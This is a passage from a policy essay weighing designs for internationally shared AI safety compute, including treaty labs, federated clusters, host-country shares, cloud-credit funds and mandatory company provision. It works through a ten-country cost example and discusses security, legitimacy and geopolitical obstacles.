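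*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, Chatham House, December 2026) argues that Britain can use its chairmanship to lead on global guardrails but needs the United States and China on board. That will be hard because, before the December 2026 summit in Florida, every G20 member backed American-led principles that favour existing regulators over new ones, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. A laboratory that lends out GPUs could fit these principles because it isn't a regulator, but Belfield's agency could not because it would certify countries.

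A smaller group of countries could move first. In April 2026 the British technology secretary said the UK would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)).

### Five designs

The plans, together with schemes that already run, reduce to five ways of providing safety compute across borders.

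| Design | Nearest proposal | Nearest working case | Can it run a job on 1,024 linked GPUs? | Does it open up closed models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty body with its own machine | "CERN for AI", MAGIC | CERN | Yes | Only if developers agree or the law compels them |
| Federation of national clusters | MAGIC's fallback of fewer than ten linked laboratories | LHC grid | Only at a member with a big enough cluster | Only if developers trust every site |
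| Lead country as host, with shares for partners | Forethought's plan | LUMI | Yes | Only if the host's agreements extend to partners |
| Pooled fund for cloud credits | A larger Alignment Project | Alignment Project, Europe's joint cloud contracts | If a supplier will sell so short a booking | Through the paid interface only |
| Capacity or access that companies must provide | Belfield's tests before release | Voluntary testing agreements | Yes, on the companies' machines | Yes |

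### Ten countries with $10 million each

A worked example helps to compare a single machine with a federation. Suppose that ten countries each have $10 million a year for safety compute and that a GPU-hour costs $2.50. Each country can keep

10,000,000 / (2.50 × 8,760) ≈ 457

Together they can run about 4,570 GPUs all year. At $4.50 per GPU-hour, the highest price quoted for October 2026, the figures fall to 254 and about 2,540.

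None of the ten national clusters would be large enough, at either price, to train a research model on 1,024 linked GPUs. The pooled machine could run four such jobs at once at the lower price and two at the higher. A one-week run takes 172,000 GPU-hours, about 4% of the 4 million that each country would get per year at $2.50. Each country could therefore do 23 of these runs a year on the pooled machine.

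Testing is different because the work can be split across clusters. Suppose an institute has 10,000 independent tests, each taking one GPU an hour. Its own 457 GPUs would finish them in 22 hours. The pooled machine would finish in three, and so would ten separate clusters if common software spread the tests among them and the other nine countries' GPUs were free. A federation is as good as a single machine for this work, but neither has an advantage over each institute using its own GPUs when all ten are busy at once.

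With the same $10 million, a country acting alone could rent 1,024 GPUs for 163 days instead of keeping 457 all year. The argument for a jointly owned machine therefore depends on how hard it is to rent many linked GPUs for a short time. Ten countries with a combined $100 million a year could negotiate one contract for such bookings without owning a machine.

The pooled machine would still be far too small to reproduce the newest models. If each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, about 40% of an H100's peak, the whole pool could train a model that needs as much computation as GPT-4 in about four months. Belfield thinks a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is possible by 2030, which would take the pool about 3,500 years. Even if ten times as many countries joined, they would have to get the most advanced models from companies.

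### How the designs compare

The earlier facilities attracted few users for up to five reasons: incompatible systems, heavy governance, no common task, better alternatives elsewhere and disputes over what each member got in return. Each proposed design avoids some of these problems but runs into others.

A treaty body with one machine would have few compatibility problems, and its staff could handle secrets under binding rules. Its main weakness is delay, because governments would have to agree on a treaty, a site, a budget and a voting system before anyone could run a job. If ten governments spent two years on this and their annual budgets lapsed in the meantime, they would forgo about 80 million GPU-hours at the illustrative price. Once the machine opened, most researchers who work on open-weight models could still rent GPUs elsewhere. The body would keep its users only if it let them run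 large jobs that commercial providers couldn't accommodate, or gave them access to models they couldn't get elsewhere.

National clusters are easier to start because each government buys its own machines and spends the money at home. The institutes also already share a task and testing software. A federation of these clusters suits open-weight models and large numbers of small tests, but it is a poor fit for secret models because each site with a copy would add to the risk of a leak.

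If one country hosts, its partners can use a machine that already exists. The UK is the obvious candidate among the middle powers. Isambard-AI has about 5,300 AI chips, more than the ten countries' pool, and AISI has better access to companies' models than any other institute outside the United States. Partners could buy fixed shares of the time, as LUMI's owners did, which would leave little to argue about over fair return. But they would depend on the host. Isambard-AI's own allocations are for people based in the UK, and a later government could give its own researchers priority. A contract could protect partners' machine time, but it couldn't oblige companies to show partners' staff models that the companies had agreed to show only to the British.

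A fund for compute credits is the quickest design. It needs no building or machine, and the Alignment Project made its awards within seven months. Researchers can choose and change their supplier. But governments that pay into a fund may want their own scientists to benefit, and the Alignment Project's grants went to only eight countries. A permanent fund that awarded credits on merit alone could lose contributors in the same way PRACE lost the goodwill of its hosts.

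### Making companies provide it

The remaining design puts the obligation on AI companies. Under Belfield's scheme, developers would first have to tell governments the results of their own safety tests. Later, independent bodies such as the national institutes would test the models, perhaps with access to the weights, and regulators could delay a release until the results were satisfactory. The UK has no such rule. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and depends on their goodwill, and argues that AISI's access to models has been under threat.

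Governments could also require companies to set computing aside for safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) lists several precedents. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use, over four years, 20% of the computing it had secured by then to work on aligning very advanced AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants minimum shares for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. Even a small share could be large compared with public facilities. If a company with a million GPUs reserved 5% of them, it would provide 50,000, about 11 times as many as the ten-country pool.

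Gan, an economist, asks who should give up the GPUs. In Gan's starting scenario, a company puts half its computing into making its AI more capable, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. Moving some of the customers' share into safety research, mostly at the start, lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These figures follow from assumed risks and rates of learning, and Gan doesn't offer them as forecasts. They suggest that timing may matter, since safety knowledge gained early reduces all the later risk, and a machine that takes years to negotiate would miss that benefit.

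Such a rule would be hard to enforce. Gan notes that cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but it's much harder to tell safety research from research that makes the model more capable. Some work does both. For example, making a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some respects and easier to sell. A company could therefore meet a quota with work it would have done anyway. Inspectors could avoid part of this problem by requiring the company to give the GPUs to outside researchers, who would choose their own projects.

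The other difficulty is jurisdiction, since most leading developers are American or Chinese. Ten middle powers could make tests a condition of selling in their markets, but a developer might respond by leaving a small market or releasing its model there late. Under a common rule, either response would cost the developer more. The 21 governments that called for mandatory testing would together have more influence than any one of them, but still much less than Washington.

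### What could play the collider's part

Physicists use the LHC grid because the collision data are available only there. For a safety facility, the most obvious equivalent is secure access to unreleased models. If developers gave outside researchers this access at only one site, researchers would apply to it even if its GPUs were old and its application forms were long.

But Ho and colleagues point out that much safety work doesn't need such a site. Evaluators can design and run many tests through a developer's interface. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need its weights, but they may not need the newest model, which companies guard most closely. This weakens the case for a site built around unreleased models. A less ambitious site could hold the weights of closed models that companies have replaced, which companies might accept. Nobody can rent those weights, and researchers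 could use them to check whether findings from open-weight models also hold for commercial ones. Companies might still refuse, since an old model can reveal how they built its successor.

A legal requirement could also bring people to a shared site. If a group of countries required a test before release and all accepted a single certificate from the site, developers would have a reason to come, much as Ford's suppliers joined Catena-X because Ford wanted their data. Civil aviation works partly like this. Ho and colleagues note that countries close their airspace to aircraft from places that the UN's aviation agency has not certified. Access to chips could also be an incentive under Belfield's plan, which would allow advanced chips to be sold only to countries with certified regulators. A certificate would attract developers rather than academics, and staff would have to prevent the tests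 from taking up all the time meant for research.

Confidential test material is another candidate. A good score means little if the developer could have trained the model on the test questions, so evaluators need unpublished ones. A joint site could hold a large collection of them, along with records of past incidents and realistic imitations of banks, hospitals and power networks for testing agents. Each institute could build some of this itself, but the tests in ten languages showed how much they gain by dividing the work. The collection would attract users less strongly than the collider does, because a rich institute could keep its own.

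GPUs alone are the least promising candidate, because their appeal would rise and fall with rental prices.

### The case for a joint facility

Supporters of a joint facility want safety research that doesn't depend on the companies whose products it examines. A public laboratory could provide benchmarks, auditing tools and data that companies have little reason to pay for because their competitors can also use them. Chatham House adds that such a laboratory would give academics and students an alternative to a career at a large technology company.

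The size of the ten-country pool limits this independence. A laboratory that can't train a frontier model has to study someone else's, and Chatham House worries that large companies could come to dominate it. A public laboratory could still choose its own questions, publish unwelcome results and pay its staff without company money. But that independence depends more on its contracts with developers than on how many GPUs it owns, because a developer that can withdraw its model after a bad result would have power over any laboratory.

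Legitimacy is a better argument for a joint body than for a national one. A country that buys an American model may not want to rely on the American government's assurance that it is safe, and other countries may doubt a British one. People are more likely to accept results from a laboratory whose staff and governors come from many countries. Forethought considers its proposed AGI project more legitimate than one run by the United States alone, and less legitimate but more feasible than one under the UN.

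But wide membership makes secrets harder to keep. Hausenloy and colleagues would let many countries join the agreement and share its benefits, while only a small, vetted group worked on the most advanced systems. The laboratory would then lose some of the legitimacy that wide membership gave it, unless each member could appoint a few inspectors with security clearance.

The argument is strongest for researchers who have no other machine. Chatham House says a joint body could bring people from countries that lack computing resources into research on AI risks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that only a modest fraction of the world's AI researchers could use a national research computer then under discussion in the United States, and Isambard-AI has a similar limit. A shared facility could admit people on merit from any member country. But a doctoral student in Nairobi might be better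 off with $20,000 of cloud credits next month than with a place in the queue for a shared machine, so this argument supports joint funding and only sometimes a joint machine.

### The case against

Opponents say a joint laboratory would come too late. To show how long big science takes, Chatham House cites the Large Hadron Collider, on which more than 10,000 scientists and engineers worked over a decade. It also gives the best reply, which is that GPUs are modular. A laboratory could start with a few hundred and add more, whereas a collider can't be used until it is finished. The agreement between governments would be the slow part, and they could shorten it by renting capacity first and negotiating over a permanent site later.

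Security is a more serious objection, because a stolen model can't be recalled. Ho and colleagues suggest restricting membership, dividing information among staff and limiting how researchers can query a model. Hausenloy and colleagues would cut the machines off from the internet and vet employees as strictly as a nuclear laboratory does. These precautions would make access harder and work slow and unpleasant for the researchers the facility was meant to attract.

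A government site's security should be compared with the security that companies actually have. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Companies may have improved since then, but a government site wouldn't necessarily be the weakest place where a model was stored. It would still add one more place to attack, so the security objection holds for any copy the research doesn't need.

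Companies may also refuse access to their models. The leading laboratories have promised to open their models to selected researchers, but Chatham House doubts how much such promises mean without legal requirements. Supporters reply that a joint body could act as a hub and bargain better than ten separate institutes. That helps with a developer that is willing but short of time, but the joint body would need a law to compel an unwilling one, and the law would work just as well for a national institute.

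The last practical objection is that a joint laboratory could draw scarce safety researchers away from companies, where they can see problems while a model is still in training. If the best of them left, the companies might become less careful. Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments, which would let researchers split their week between a company and the laboratory. These would create conflicts of interest whenever the laboratory tested that company's model. Hausenloy and colleagues note that researchers don't have to live near the machine, so a laboratory could use people from many universities without moving them. The loss would be smaller still if the laboratory attracted scientists from other fields, as Ho and colleagues hope, but it would have to train them first.

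International politics may matter more than any of this. Chatham House says starting an international body is arguably harder now than after the Second World War, because most leading developers are in the United States and China, which are competing over technology. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that this competition could lead to war or to people losing control of AI, and that the United States should put more effort into working with others on safety. A safety laboratory is one of the easier things for rivals to share, since they can exchange test methods without exchanging models. But some tests measure how well a model can attack computer networks, and neither government is likely to let the other's scientists watch those.

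*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that a crisis could bring about the coordination that governments have so far failed to achieve. Forethought wants detailed plans ready in case political opinion changes suddenly. A crisis would favour designs that can start within weeks. Governments could put money into an existing fund, buy partners a share of a machine already running, or order companies to open their models to inspectors. They couldn't negotiate a treaty, choose a site and build a data centre in that time unless they had settled most of the terms beforehand.
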